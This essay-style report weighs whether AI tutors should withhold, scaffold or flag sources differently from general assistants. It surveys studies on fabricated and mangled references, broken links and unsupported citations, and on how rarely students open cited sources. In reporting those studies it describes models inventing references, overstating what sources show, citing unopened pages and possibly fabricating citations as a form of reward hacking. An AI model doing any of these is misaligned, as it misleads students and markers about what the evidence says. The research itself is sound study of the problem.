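# Should AI tutors behave differently from AI assistants when supplying sources?

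## What a student asks for when asking for sources

Students at school and university now routinely use AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among other things, they ask for sources, meaning articles, books or web pages that they can read and cite. A general-purpose model normally tries to supply them. People disagree about whether an AI tutor should do the same, since finding and judging sources is one of the skills a student is meant to learn.

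Take a first-year undergraduate who has to write an essay on whether phone bans in schools raise exam results. She asks an AI model for five peer-reviewed articles, meaning articles that other researchers vetted before a journal published them. She could get any of these replies:

- An assistant returns five references in the citation style her department uses, with a sentence on the findings of each, and offers to draft the paragraph that cites them.
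- A withholding tutor gives no titles and tells her openly that it is holding them back. It names a database that her library subscribes to, asks what she would search for besides "phone ban", and offers to look over whatever she brings back.
- A scaffolding tutor gives two references and goes through the first with her. Can she find the article in the library catalogue? Did the researchers measure exam results, or something nearby such as attention in class? She checks the second article alone and then looks for three more.
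- An uncertainty-disclosing tutor gives all five and marks how far she can rely on each. It opened two of the articles during a web search. It generated the other three without looking anything up, so the year or even the title could be wrong, and it tells her to find those three before she uses them.

She may well like the first reply best, and if the essay is due tomorrow she has a point.

### Assistant and tutor

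An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI model that by default aims to complete the task the user asks for. An AI tutor is an AI model that someone has instructed or trained to improve what the user can later do without it. You can judge how well the assistant did from the student's reference list the same day, but to judge the tutor you would have to wait until next term and see how well the student finds sources unaided for an essay on another subject.

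AI help can improve a student's work without a matching gain in learning. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (Fan and Liu, 2026) distinguishes better work produced with AI help from learning that a student can demonstrate independently. It cites a 2025 experiment by Y. Fan and others on 117 university students, in which the group with ChatGPT improved their essays more but showed no significant advantage in gaining or transferring knowledge. The experiment concerned essay writing, so it gives a reason to suspect the same gap in finding references but does not measure it.

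The same underlying model can act as a tutor or an assistant, and often a few sentences of instruction make the difference. Some companies now offer a study mode, a setting that makes a general assistant act as a tutor. Students also set this up themselves. Keenan, Smith and Seyfried (2026), in *Generative AI and the social science PhD*, surveyed just over 300 doctoral students in the UK and held focus groups with 23. One participant had customised an AI so that, when someone asks what a concept is, it poses three questions that lead towards the answer instead of giving a definition. Another had received good library training but still preferred AI, because sometimes "you just want a quick and dirty search". Either of them could want the opposite kind of help an hour later.

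### What the sources are for

A reference is the set of details that identify a source, such as author, title, year and link. A citation is the use of a reference to support a particular claim. The phone-ban student asked for five references. When she uses one of them to support her claim that bans raise marks in mathematics, she makes a citation. Either can be wrong on its own. A model can produce a reference to an article that does not exist, and a real article may not support the claim it is cited for. Verification means checking that a source exists, that the reference describes it correctly, that the source is trustworthy, and that it supports the claim. The first two checks take a minute with a library catalogue, but the other two require reading.

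Real requests are more mixed than the example suggests. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates over an academic year, and put requests for academic citations in their own category. In most of the examples they print, the student already had the source, such as Hobbes's *Leviathan* or a web link, and wanted the citation formatted. One student had only authors' names and years and wanted the full references. Another wanted an argument about a story with at least one properly cited quotation. The chats involved older models, but students still need to do all these tasks. A tutor seems to gain little by refusing to format a reference to a book the student already has, unless the lesson is on formatting. The dispute is about students like the one with the phone-ban essay, who have no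 source yet.

Whether a tutor should withhold a source depends on what the student wants it for. Suppose she asks how a phone ban could affect marks, and the tutor attaches a reference to its explanation. The reference lets her check the explanation or read further, so it would be odd for a tutor to withhold it. She needs the source to be real and to support the explanation, as does anyone who asks an assistant the same question.

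A marker may take the bibliography of a student's graded work as a record of what the student found and read. A list from a model can mislead the marker about that even if every entry is accurate. How much this matters depends on what the assignment tests. If the marks are for the argument, a model's list may do no more harm than the reading lists lecturers often hand out, provided the student reads what is on it. If some of the marks are for the search, the model has done part of the assessed work.

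A student may also need practice in research itself. A library-skills exercise on the same topic might ask for five articles. The student learns from the hour of searching, including from the search terms that turn up nothing and the article that looks right until it proves to be about classroom attention. A finished list would take away that practice, and nobody needs the articles themselves, since the lecturer probably has better ones already.

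A student with any of these purposes could type the same request for five peer-reviewed articles on school phone bans, so that sentence alone is not enough for a model to identify the student's purpose.

### Who is asking

A fourteen-year-old with the phone-ban question probably has no access to journal databases and could not follow the statistics in most of the articles. Sending her to search alone may teach her very little; she needs someone to narrow the task first. The undergraduate has a library login and will need to search again within weeks, so learning how is worth the time. A doctoral student has usually done many searches already, so guidance through the basics would mostly slow that student down. However, a false reference in a thesis does more harm than one in a first-year essay.

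AI use also varies with experience, at least among working researchers, with newer researchers using it more. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in March 2026. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that about 48% of those with under three years' experience often use AI for gathering information and editing papers, compared with 34% of those with twenty years or more.

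Seniority is only a rough guide to what help someone needs, though. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law, and concluded that judging AI output depends on knowing the field. A doctoral student working in a neighbouring discipline is not much better placed to judge an answer than a first-year. In a survey by Dartmouth College in the United States, students' opinions about AI differed twice as much between fields of study as between class years (Dartmouth, 2026). Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) conclude in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, the working paper behind that survey, that rules for AI should vary with discipline and context. Their questions covered AI in coursework generally, so the finding bears on sources only indirectly, but it does count against a rule based only on the student's year.

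### How many students do this

In some surveys, nearly all students use AI for coursework. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work. In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* surveyed about 3,800 students online in October 2025 and found that 57% used AI for coursework weekly. More than half of those students said their school discourages or prohibits AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for help with schoolwork.

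There is less data on finding sources. The most direct figure is in ProQuest's *Students don't want AI to think for them* (2026), which summarises a survey of more than 500 students worldwide. The survey was run by Clarivate, which sells research databases and AI tools to libraries. Nearly half the students said they use AI to find scholarly sources. When asked where they begin a project, 31% named a general assistant and 10% the library's website or databases. EBSCO, another database vendor, asked a similar question on a five-point scale from "never" to "almost always", and published the answers of about 300 students in an undated white paper, *AI Impacts on User Research Behavior*. Other surveys include related questions with different wording.

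| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProQuest | Undergraduates and graduate students, worldwide | Using AI to find scholarly sources | Nearly half |
| EBSCO | Students | Using AI to find the most relevant sources on a topic (top two points of five) | 43% |
| Gallup | US college students (apparently only those who use AI) | Using AI daily or weekly for research for papers | 45% |
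| Stephenson and Armstrong | UK undergraduates | Ever using AI to search the internet for assessed work | 36% |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | UK undergraduates | Using AI weekly to "discover and understand" sources that do not involve AI | 53% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Ever using chatbots to research a topic for school | 48% |

Probably between a third and a half of students use AI to help find sources, though the higher figures call for caution. The Gallup percentage appears to leave out students who do not use AI, because Gallup's figure for using AI at least weekly for help with coursework they do not understand is 64%, higher than the 57% of all students who use it weekly for any coursework. The share of all students who research papers with AI every week is therefore probably below 45%. The 53% in the UK survey covers understanding sources as well as finding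 them, and the survey counts lecture notes as sources. None of the questions separates students who asked for a finished list from those who asked for better search terms, which is the difference that matters most here.

Students do seem to use AI more to work with articles they already have than to find new ones. In the EBSCO survey, 60% chose one of the top two points on the scale for summarising long articles or chapters, compared with the 43% for finding sources. The UK figures show a similar pattern, with 49% having used AI to summarise an article for assessed work and 36% having used it to search the internet.

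### Three proposals and a rival

One of the UK undergraduates said AI had "helped me tremendously to get many sources to write essays about". Another said it "has made me less likely to do independent research". They could be describing the same habit. Three proposals for AI tutors try to address the second student's complaint.

Withholding means openly declining to give a finished reference, for a time or altogether, so that the student has to find the source. Scaffolding is temporary support that lets learners do a task they can't yet manage alone. With sources, the tutor guides the student through verification and does less of the work each time. In the remaining proposal, the model finds the sources and states its uncertainty about each reference more strongly than a general assistant would.

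Ammari and colleagues suggest something close to all three. They reason that a fluent, confident answer gives a student no signal that anything needs checking, so designers should restore some friction by withholding the immediate answer, prompting the user to predict or verify, and showing which claims have weak support. They drew these ideas from chat logs and did not test them. Their suggestions are for chat interfaces in general and include no special rule for tutors.

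The case for tutors and assistants behaving alike is easiest to make for warnings about uncertainty. If a model has grounds to doubt the year of an article, a journalist on a deadline needs to know that as much as a student does. Without such grounds, a stronger warning would misinform the student. Anyone who favors stronger warnings for students therefore has to explain their purpose. The likely answer is that beginners read the same words differently from experts, which could be tested.

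Supporters of the rival view object that if the tutor withholds sources, the phone-ban student can open another tab and have her five references in seconds, so the tutor may lose her without teaching her anything. Lecturers are also often better placed to decide when students should search for themselves. A lecturer may give out a reading list in week one and set a search exercise in week five, whereas the model often has no information about where the student is in the course.

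The rival view is weakest on the library-skills exercise, where completing the task for the student defeats its purpose. Defenders of the view can answer that she should ask for coaching, which any good assistant would give. This works for students who know what they need to practise, but a first-year who has never come across a false reference may not know that checking references is a skill.

Students in the Clarivate survey wanted an AI that acts as a mentor and challenges their reasoning. They also ranked links to original sources and bibliographies as the features that most help them trust a tool. A tutor that withholds all five references gives the phone-ban student the mentoring but not the links.

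## How AI models produce references and how they fail

When the phone-ban student asks for five articles, a model can generate the references from what it learned in training, search the web, or search a fixed collection such as her course readings. The replies can look identical to her, but each method fails in different ways, and some failures are much harder to catch than others.

| Failure | What it might look like in her list | What it takes to catch it |
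|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | An article with a plausible title that nobody wrote | A search for the title |
| Wrong details | A real article with the wrong year or a missing co-author | A look at the publisher's record |
| Dead link | A report that a ministry has since taken off its website | A click, then a search for another copy |
| Unsupported citation | A real study of attention in class, cited for exam results | Reading the article |
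| Poor choice | Five real articles, all from one research group that favours bans | Knowing what else exists |

Published error rates often combine the first two rows. Many studies label a reference "hallucinated" whenever no database record matches it closely, which includes both real articles with mangled titles and articles that never existed.

### Recall from training

A language model generates text one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. When it writes a reference this way, it receives only the student's request and looks nothing up. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GHOSTCITE* that the model combines author names, title words and journal names that tend to occur together in a field. References follow rigid templates, so the result looks right whether or not the article exists. The most likely continuation at each step is usually correct for a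 famous article, but for an obscure one the model may start with a real author and add a title that author never wrote.

Xu and colleagues collected 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found that between 14% and 95% were fabricated, depending on the model. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models the same requests in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI research, then checked the resulting 69,557 references against three scholarly databases. By this count, the fabricated share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Between generations, the share fell from 45.3% to 11.4% for OpenAI's small model but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% for Anthropic's. Naser tested only small and mid-sized models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

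The range probably overstates how many works do not exist. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. More than half of the failures scored between 65 and 79. A separate model with web access looked up 75 references from that band and confirmed 71 as real. If the whole band counts as real, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the rate for all ten models together falls from about 42% to about 17%. Many errors in recall are therefore distorted references to real articles. A student can often find the real article from a distorted reference, but only if she notices the problem.

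The models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for "recent and influential" papers, and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser suggests that older, much-discussed works appear in more of the training text. All ten models showed the difference, so its direction seems reliable. Its size is less certain, because both figures are higher than the overall rate of 42%. The overall rate may include an easier task in which the models picked papers from a supplied list. Fabrication rates also varied by subject, from 26.6% in AI research to 50.1% in structural engineering. The study did not cover education research, which the phone-ban student needs.

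Naser also reports that no model offered references unprompted in 3,030 answers, and concludes that asking for references causes models to fabricate them. But the models had been instructed not to cite anything in those answers, so the result shows only that they can follow that instruction. It does not show what they do when a student asks an ordinary question without mentioning sources.

Gaps in a model's memory may not be the only cause of fabricated references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) aims to test whether later training also encourages models to fabricate them by rewarding answers that look well sourced. If it does, making models larger would not be enough to fix the problem.

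*NitiBench+* (2026) tested models of late 2026 on questions about Thai law. Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections of statutes from memory and invented one. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented about 0.2%. These rates are much lower than Naser's, but the task is easier. Sections are numbered, so a model that guesses section 40 of a long act will usually name something that exists, even if it has nothing to do with the question. A guessed reference to a journal article is much less likely to match a real one. Still, the figures suggest that the newest models can cite some kinds of document from memory and invent almost none.

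### Web search

Most large AI products can now search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, followed the process through 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through models released in the first half of 2026. For the phone-ban request, the steps would be these:

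1. The model either starts a search or answers from memory. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched 140 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times. A student whose model does not search gets references by recall, and she may not realise it.
2. The model turns her request into short queries, typically two to four of them. If it drops "exam results" and keeps "phone ban", the rest of the process starts from the wrong question.
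3. A search engine returns links, on average about 14 per request on DeepSeek and 43 on ChatGPT. An article that the engine misses is unlikely to reach her.
4. The model writes an answer from the results and its own memory, and attaches a handful of links. It can attach the wrong one. At least 15% of the claims in the answers had no support in any page the search had returned.

Fabricated links were rare in these conversations, at 2% or less of the links drawn from search results on each platform. The true rate may be even lower. The researchers called a link fabricated if it gave a "not found" error and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, held no copy. But the search engine had returned these links, so some of the pages probably existed and disappeared before the archive copied them.

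Models from 2024 and 2025 did worse on the same kind of test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of links were fabricated, and 5% to 18% failed to open for whatever reason. The worst was Gemini's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Only 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's deep research mode were fabricated, and most of its broken links had once worked. The researchers also collected 168,021 links from three somewhat newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. About 8% did not open, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

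A working link does not guarantee a correct reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference, with search switched on. Only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. Most of the errors were gaps, such as a missing issue number or DOI (an article's permanent identifier). The models invented under 2% of the details. They got about 93% of details right for famous papers and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched for nearly all of them. These errors affect students who only want a reference formatted as well as those who need the model to find a source.

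### A fixed course collection

A course-grounded tutor answers from materials the instructor chose. Typically the software cuts the readings into passages, finds those closest to the student's question, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer that cites the readings. Because the software has a complete list of permitted sources, which doesn't exist for the open web, it can delete any reference that is not on the list.

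A filter that deletes references outside the supplied records would rarely have to remove anything, judging by *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026). Eleven models each picked about ten works at a time from records they were given. Five never cited a work outside the records, and the worst, GPT-4.1 mini, did so about 1.1% of the time. The researchers removed those citations automatically. The task was selecting references, not tutoring, but the mechanism is the same.

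A database behind the model is no guarantee if the model can still write whatever it likes. Fabrication persists in legal research tools that query a collection of court cases before they answer, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

When a tutor must answer from the course readings, the more likely problem is a real source that does not fit the question. The software may pick the wrong passage, or the readings may not cover the question at all. Suppose a student asks how phone bans affect exam results, but the course's only two articles on phone bans are about attention in class. The tutor may stretch one of them to cover exam results, when it should tell the student that the readings do not answer her question. The quality of the sources also depends entirely on the instructor, who may have chosen them well or may not have updated the list since 2019.

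### Whether the source supports the claim

Unsupported citations can arise on any of the three routes, and in models that search they are far more common than fabricated references. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models write research reports from the web, then compared each cited claim with the linked page (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026.

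When researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150 per report, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine.

I would not read these percentages as exact, an outside statistician might say, and the method gives two reasons for caution.

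The software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so some failures involve sentences the citation may never have been meant to cover. An AI model made the judgments, although the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand.

Models from the second half of 2026 still overstate what their sources show. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) compared each main conclusion in AI-written reports with everything the report cited. On their largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially stronger than the evidence, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Most of these overstatements were matters of degree, such as presenting a result from one setting as a general truth. The rates are rough because an AI model was the judge here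 too, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its flags.

This is partly because the models often cite pages they have not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was mostly short snippets. A snippet about phone bans might mention higher marks but leave out that only the weakest pupils gained.

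The researchers then gave two of the models the full text of the cited documents, turned search off, and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. A course-grounded tutor similarly has its readings available. Although the experiment used research reports rather than answers to students, it suggests that such a tutor needs careful instructions as well as good readings.

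### Which works the models recommend

A list of references can pass every check described so far and still give a lopsided picture of the subject. In Naser's audit, 77% to 92% of the real references were to free-to-read articles, compared with a little over half of the published literature. The recommended papers also had far more citations than usual, with a median of about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, in fields where the median is 50 to 100.

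This can help a first-year undergraduate, because she can open a free, well-known article and probably ought to know about it. But it misleads her if she takes the list for a fair sample of the research. The best-known study of phone bans may be the one with the most striking result, and later studies that failed to reproduce that result would have had less time to gather citations.

Searching the web also skews a model's sources toward a few sites. Amani and colleagues found that ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's, with Reddit and YouTube near the top for both. These results came from everyday conversations, so a request for peer-reviewed articles would presumably turn up fewer videos.

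Models also miss many relevant papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven deep research systems searched for older papers with measurements of a heart-muscle protein. Even the best system missed about half of the papers that experts had listed. That search was narrow and technical, and an essay needs only five good sources, not every relevant one. Such gaps would matter more to a doctoral student who has to show that nothing important is missing.

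### False references in published papers

Some of these errors get past the people who use the models. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (which host papers posted before peer review) and one archive of journal articles. They looked for titles that no database contained. Some references failed that test long before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above the earlier failure rate. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, projecting the last four months from the trend up to August.

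In August 2025 this was only 0.2% to 0.4% of all references in three of the collections, and 1.9% in SSRN, a server for social science and law. These rates are far lower than those in the laboratory tests, as one would expect, since many authors don't use AI for references and others remove the errors they find.

Researchers whose papers contained fabricated references had less experience than those who wrote comparable papers. Senior authors on these papers had published between 27% and 73% fewer earlier papers, depending on the collection. Papers by one author or a small team also had more fabricated references. Newer researchers may use AI more, or they may be less able to recognise a title that does not belong, and the audit cannot separate these explanations. Students have even less experience, so either explanation would give some reason to worry about them.

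The fabricated references also favoured already prominent scholars. When they named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were somewhat over-represented as well. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, which fits Naser's finding about famous papers. Removing the fabricated references would therefore leave much of the bias towards prominent authors in place.

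### What automatic checking can fix

Software can catch many of these errors before a student sees them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch built a tool called urlhealth that a model can run on its own links. It tries to open each link, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine if the page is missing, and labels the link as live, dead, probably fabricated or unknown. The model can then replace the bad links and check again. In a test on 435 questions, the share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

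Another breakdown in the same paper labels 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably fabricated, so the true remainder may be above 1% for that model. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. Academic publishers do both, so the phone-ban student's articles are among the harder ones to check. The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged.

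Other tools deal with the reference itself. Rao and Callison-Burch had their three models correct each reference against a record fetched from a bibliographic database, which raised the share with no errors from 50.9% to 78.3%. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a cited paper exists. Given 100 references known to be fabricated, it flagged 66 as probably fabricated and 28 as partial matches, and passed 6 as genuine. Checks can also reject real references. Of 75 references that Naser's software had classed as fabricated, 8 turned out to be real. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated titles have begun to appear in Google Scholar because published papers cite them. A quick search for the title is therefore becoming a weaker test.

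Small error rates add up over a list. Suppose each reference is bad with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* references in the list are then good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one bad reference is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that one reference is bad | Where a similar rate occurs | At least one bad in a list of 5 | At least one bad in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
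| 11.4% | Best model in Naser's audit, without search | 45% | 91% |
| 5% | Average fabricated-link rate for ordinary search in Rao and colleagues' first test | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | Roughly the ceiling for broken links after checking | 5% | 18% |

In practice the errors are not independent. A model that does poorly on an obscure topic will probably get several references wrong at once. If every reference in one list in twenty were bad and all the other lists were correct, 5% of references would still be bad, but a student would have a 5% chance of getting a bad one instead of 23%. The table is therefore closer to a worst case for a given average error rate, but it shows why a model that gets 95% of references right can still produce a flawed list fairly often.

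If a list of references has a 23% chance of including a false one, there is a decent case for a tutor that withholds references or makes the student check each one, to keep false ones out of her essay. At 5% the case is weaker, and a company that can get the rate down to 1% for students can do the same for everyone else. Citations that don't support the claim and one-sided selections of sources are still common, and software is much worse at catching them than at catching false references, but they also affect anyone who asks for sources. The need for better accuracy is therefore mostly a reason to improve both tutors and assistants.

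The argument from learning never depended on the error rate, since even a flawless list would leave the student without practice in searching.

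## What students do with the sources they are given

Suppose the phone-ban student gets the five references she asked for, each with a sentence on what the researchers found. To get the full benefit of one, she has to notice it, open it, read enough to see what the researchers measured, and compare that with the claim before using it in her essay. But she can skip these steps and paste a reference into her bibliography without opening the article. In studies that recorded what people do with references from an AI model, people did no more than glance at most of them, and used some of the unopened ones in essays anyway.

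### From noticing to opening

The most direct evidence on students comes from a very small study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), in which 12 undergraduates used the mid-2025 versions of nine AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The students asked set questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged whether each answer was accurate. The researchers gave them no instructions about references and measured how often they hovered over one, which brings up a preview in most of the products, and how often they clicked on one. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference, and they still rated their satisfaction with most products above 4 out of 5.

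With only 12 students, one who clicked often could shift these percentages noticeably, so they are a rough indication at best. Mouse movements also don't show whether a student read the name of a source on the screen and decided that it looked sound. The stakes were low, too. A student who already knows why leaves turn red has little reason to open a botany page, whereas the phone-ban student has to hand in her essay. Still, the students were asked only to judge accuracy, and they mostly did it without the sources.

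An experiment with older participants, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), comes closer to her situation. It asked 372 American adults, aged 45 on average, to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. They got their information from a model that searched the web and cited what it found. They had just watched a compulsory video on how to open the sources, and had to cite at least four different ones in the essay. Each person saw about 26 citations and used about five.

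On average, participants hovered over sources 23 to 41 times, depending on the screen layout, but opened one only 1.2 to 4.5 times. They kept a source open for roughly 15 to 20 seconds, about long enough to skim an article's summary. In the layout with the fewest openings, participants must have cited most of their sources without opening them, though they may have read the preview, which gave the title, the website and a snippet of text. The phone-ban student might learn from a preview that an article is about phones in schools, but would be less likely to learn whether the researchers measured exam results or attention.

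Layout strongly affected how often people opened sources. They opened the fewest when resting the mouse on a citation showed a preview. When the details stayed hidden until someone clicked, people opened sources nearly four times as often, so an easy preview may take the place of a click. Essay quality also matters. With the sources in a column beside the text, essays scored better for critical thinking, as judged by an AI model, as the number of citations grew. In most of the other layouts, scores stayed flat or fell as citations increased. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes another design, which unfolds the evidence behind each citation step by step. People opened more papers with it than with an ordinary chat tool, where the median was two. An assistant could adopt any of these layouts as easily as a tutor could.

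### A tutor that cites the course readings

A course-grounded tutor might do better, since it cites readings that students need for the course anyway. In *BLADE*, Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr (2026) tested one in an advanced undergraduate course at the University of Florida on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The tutor, also called BLADE, searches the textbook, project files and lecture transcripts, explains the concept a student asks about, and cites the passages it used, giving the minute of the recording for lectures. It declines to solve assignments. The researchers designed it to send students to the readings.

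Eighty-five of the roughly 200 students on the course volunteered to take three extra quizzes in autumn 2025, in return for a little course credit that did not depend on their scores. The quizzes were multiple choice, with six questions on average. Each student could use only BLADE for one quiz, only the course materials for another, and both for the third, and the researchers rotated the order. Monitoring software blocked everything else, including ChatGPT. After each quiz, the students reported what they had used.

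| What the 85 students could use | Used only BLADE | Used only the materials | Used both | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 48 | – | – | 37 |
| Course materials | – | 37 | – | 48 |
| BLADE and course materials | 24 | 11 | 18 | 32 |

When students had access to both the tutor, BLADE, and the course materials it cited, 28.2% used only BLADE and 21.2% used both. More than half of the 42 students who consulted BLADE therefore did not go to the materials. The researchers did not log whether anyone opened a cited passage, so the number who followed a citation is unknown. Some of the 18 who used both may have gone to the textbook on their own.

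Scores did not differ significantly among the three conditions. By the published averages, the 85 students scored about 66% with BLADE, 67% with the materials and 68% with both. Among students with access to both, those who chose to use both averaged 62%, compared with 74% for those who used only BLADE and 75% for those who used only the materials. In a statistical model that adjusted for quiz difficulty and differences between students, using both was associated with a score about 15 points lower than using BLADE alone.

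This may be because the students chose for themselves what to use, and a student who is stuck has more reason to look in a second place. It therefore doesn't establish that opening the readings does harm, perhaps by splitting a student's attention. Adjusting for general ability doesn't rule out this explanation, since the same student may do well on one quiz and struggle on the next. The researchers did control access to both, and that access shows no sign of lowering scores.

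Students also had little reason to read further for the quizzes, because the scores did not count and they had already watched the lectures. In every condition, more than a third used nothing at all. The volunteers may also have been keener on AI tutors than their classmates. For the phone-ban student, the result applies mainly to references that a tutor attaches to an explanation. If the explanation answers the question, many students will probably read no further. Her essay is different because she needs the articles themselves, but He and Liu's participants also needed sources and opened few of them.

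### Catching a wrong answer

Students who skip the sources still get correct information as long as the model is right. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested what happens when it is wrong. They built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with access to an online textbook and a search engine, and could ask the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could report a problem with any answer by clicking a button below it, and the researchers paid them a small bonus for doing so.

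Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from Li's university. Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign participants to these groups purely by chance, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the groups. Some participants may also have noticed an error without reporting it, but if most had noticed, their answers should have suffered much less.

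The errors reduced accuracy most among people who knew little statistics beforehand and among women. People with less chatbot experience and those whose first language was not English were less likely to report an error. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported errors more often.

In interviews and survey answers, some participants said they checked an answer only when it clashed with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for an expert to save time, but a beginner may know too little to notice a clash. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, list mental overload and a preference for quick results as other likely reasons students don't check answers.

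All the planted errors were in explanations of statistics, not in references, so how well the result applies to references depends on what is wrong with them. Searching for the title will often expose a fabricated reference, and the phone-ban student can do that without knowing the subject. A citation that doesn't support its claim is more like the errors in the experiment. If the tutor cites a study of attention in class as proof that bans raise marks, the claim sounds reasonable and contradicts nothing she knows, so she wouldn't check it if she checks only what seems odd.

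### What students say about checking

In Fan and Liu's survey of 313 students in China in the summer of 2026, 91.6% agreed that they verify what AI tells them, and 74.4% thought they had become better at judging whether its answers are accurate. One interviewee consults authoritative sources for data and citations but admitted that "my judgment is not yet that strong".

This is far from the 12% click rate. The two figures come from different students, using products about a year apart. People also tend to describe their own habits favourably, and someone who checks one important fact a week can truthfully agree that they verify AI output, even if they don't open most references.

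Students also count different things as checking. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognise false answers from AI. Only 46% of the usable comments mentioned verification. In the rest, students judged the answer itself, for example as illogical or too general. Of the comments that mentioned verification, 70% described using another source, such as lecture slides, a book or a test run of the code, and the other 30% described repeating the question to the same model or asking how confident it was.

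Asking the model about a reference again can help, because if it names a different author each time, the student has good reason to doubt the reference. Asking for a link can help too, provided she opens it. After encountering fabricated references, one of Fan and Liu's interviewees now asks for the link and checks "whether the paper actually exists". But a model can repeat the same mistake. Another interviewee treated agreement between different AI answers as a check, although two models may share an error.

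Some of the engineering students took a lack of sources as a sign that an answer was false. That is partly reasonable, but it means a reference may reassure a student who never opens it. Ouyang and Narechania's students were mostly satisfied with answers whose links they had not clicked. A false reference could therefore do more harm than no reference, by making a doubtful claim look checked.

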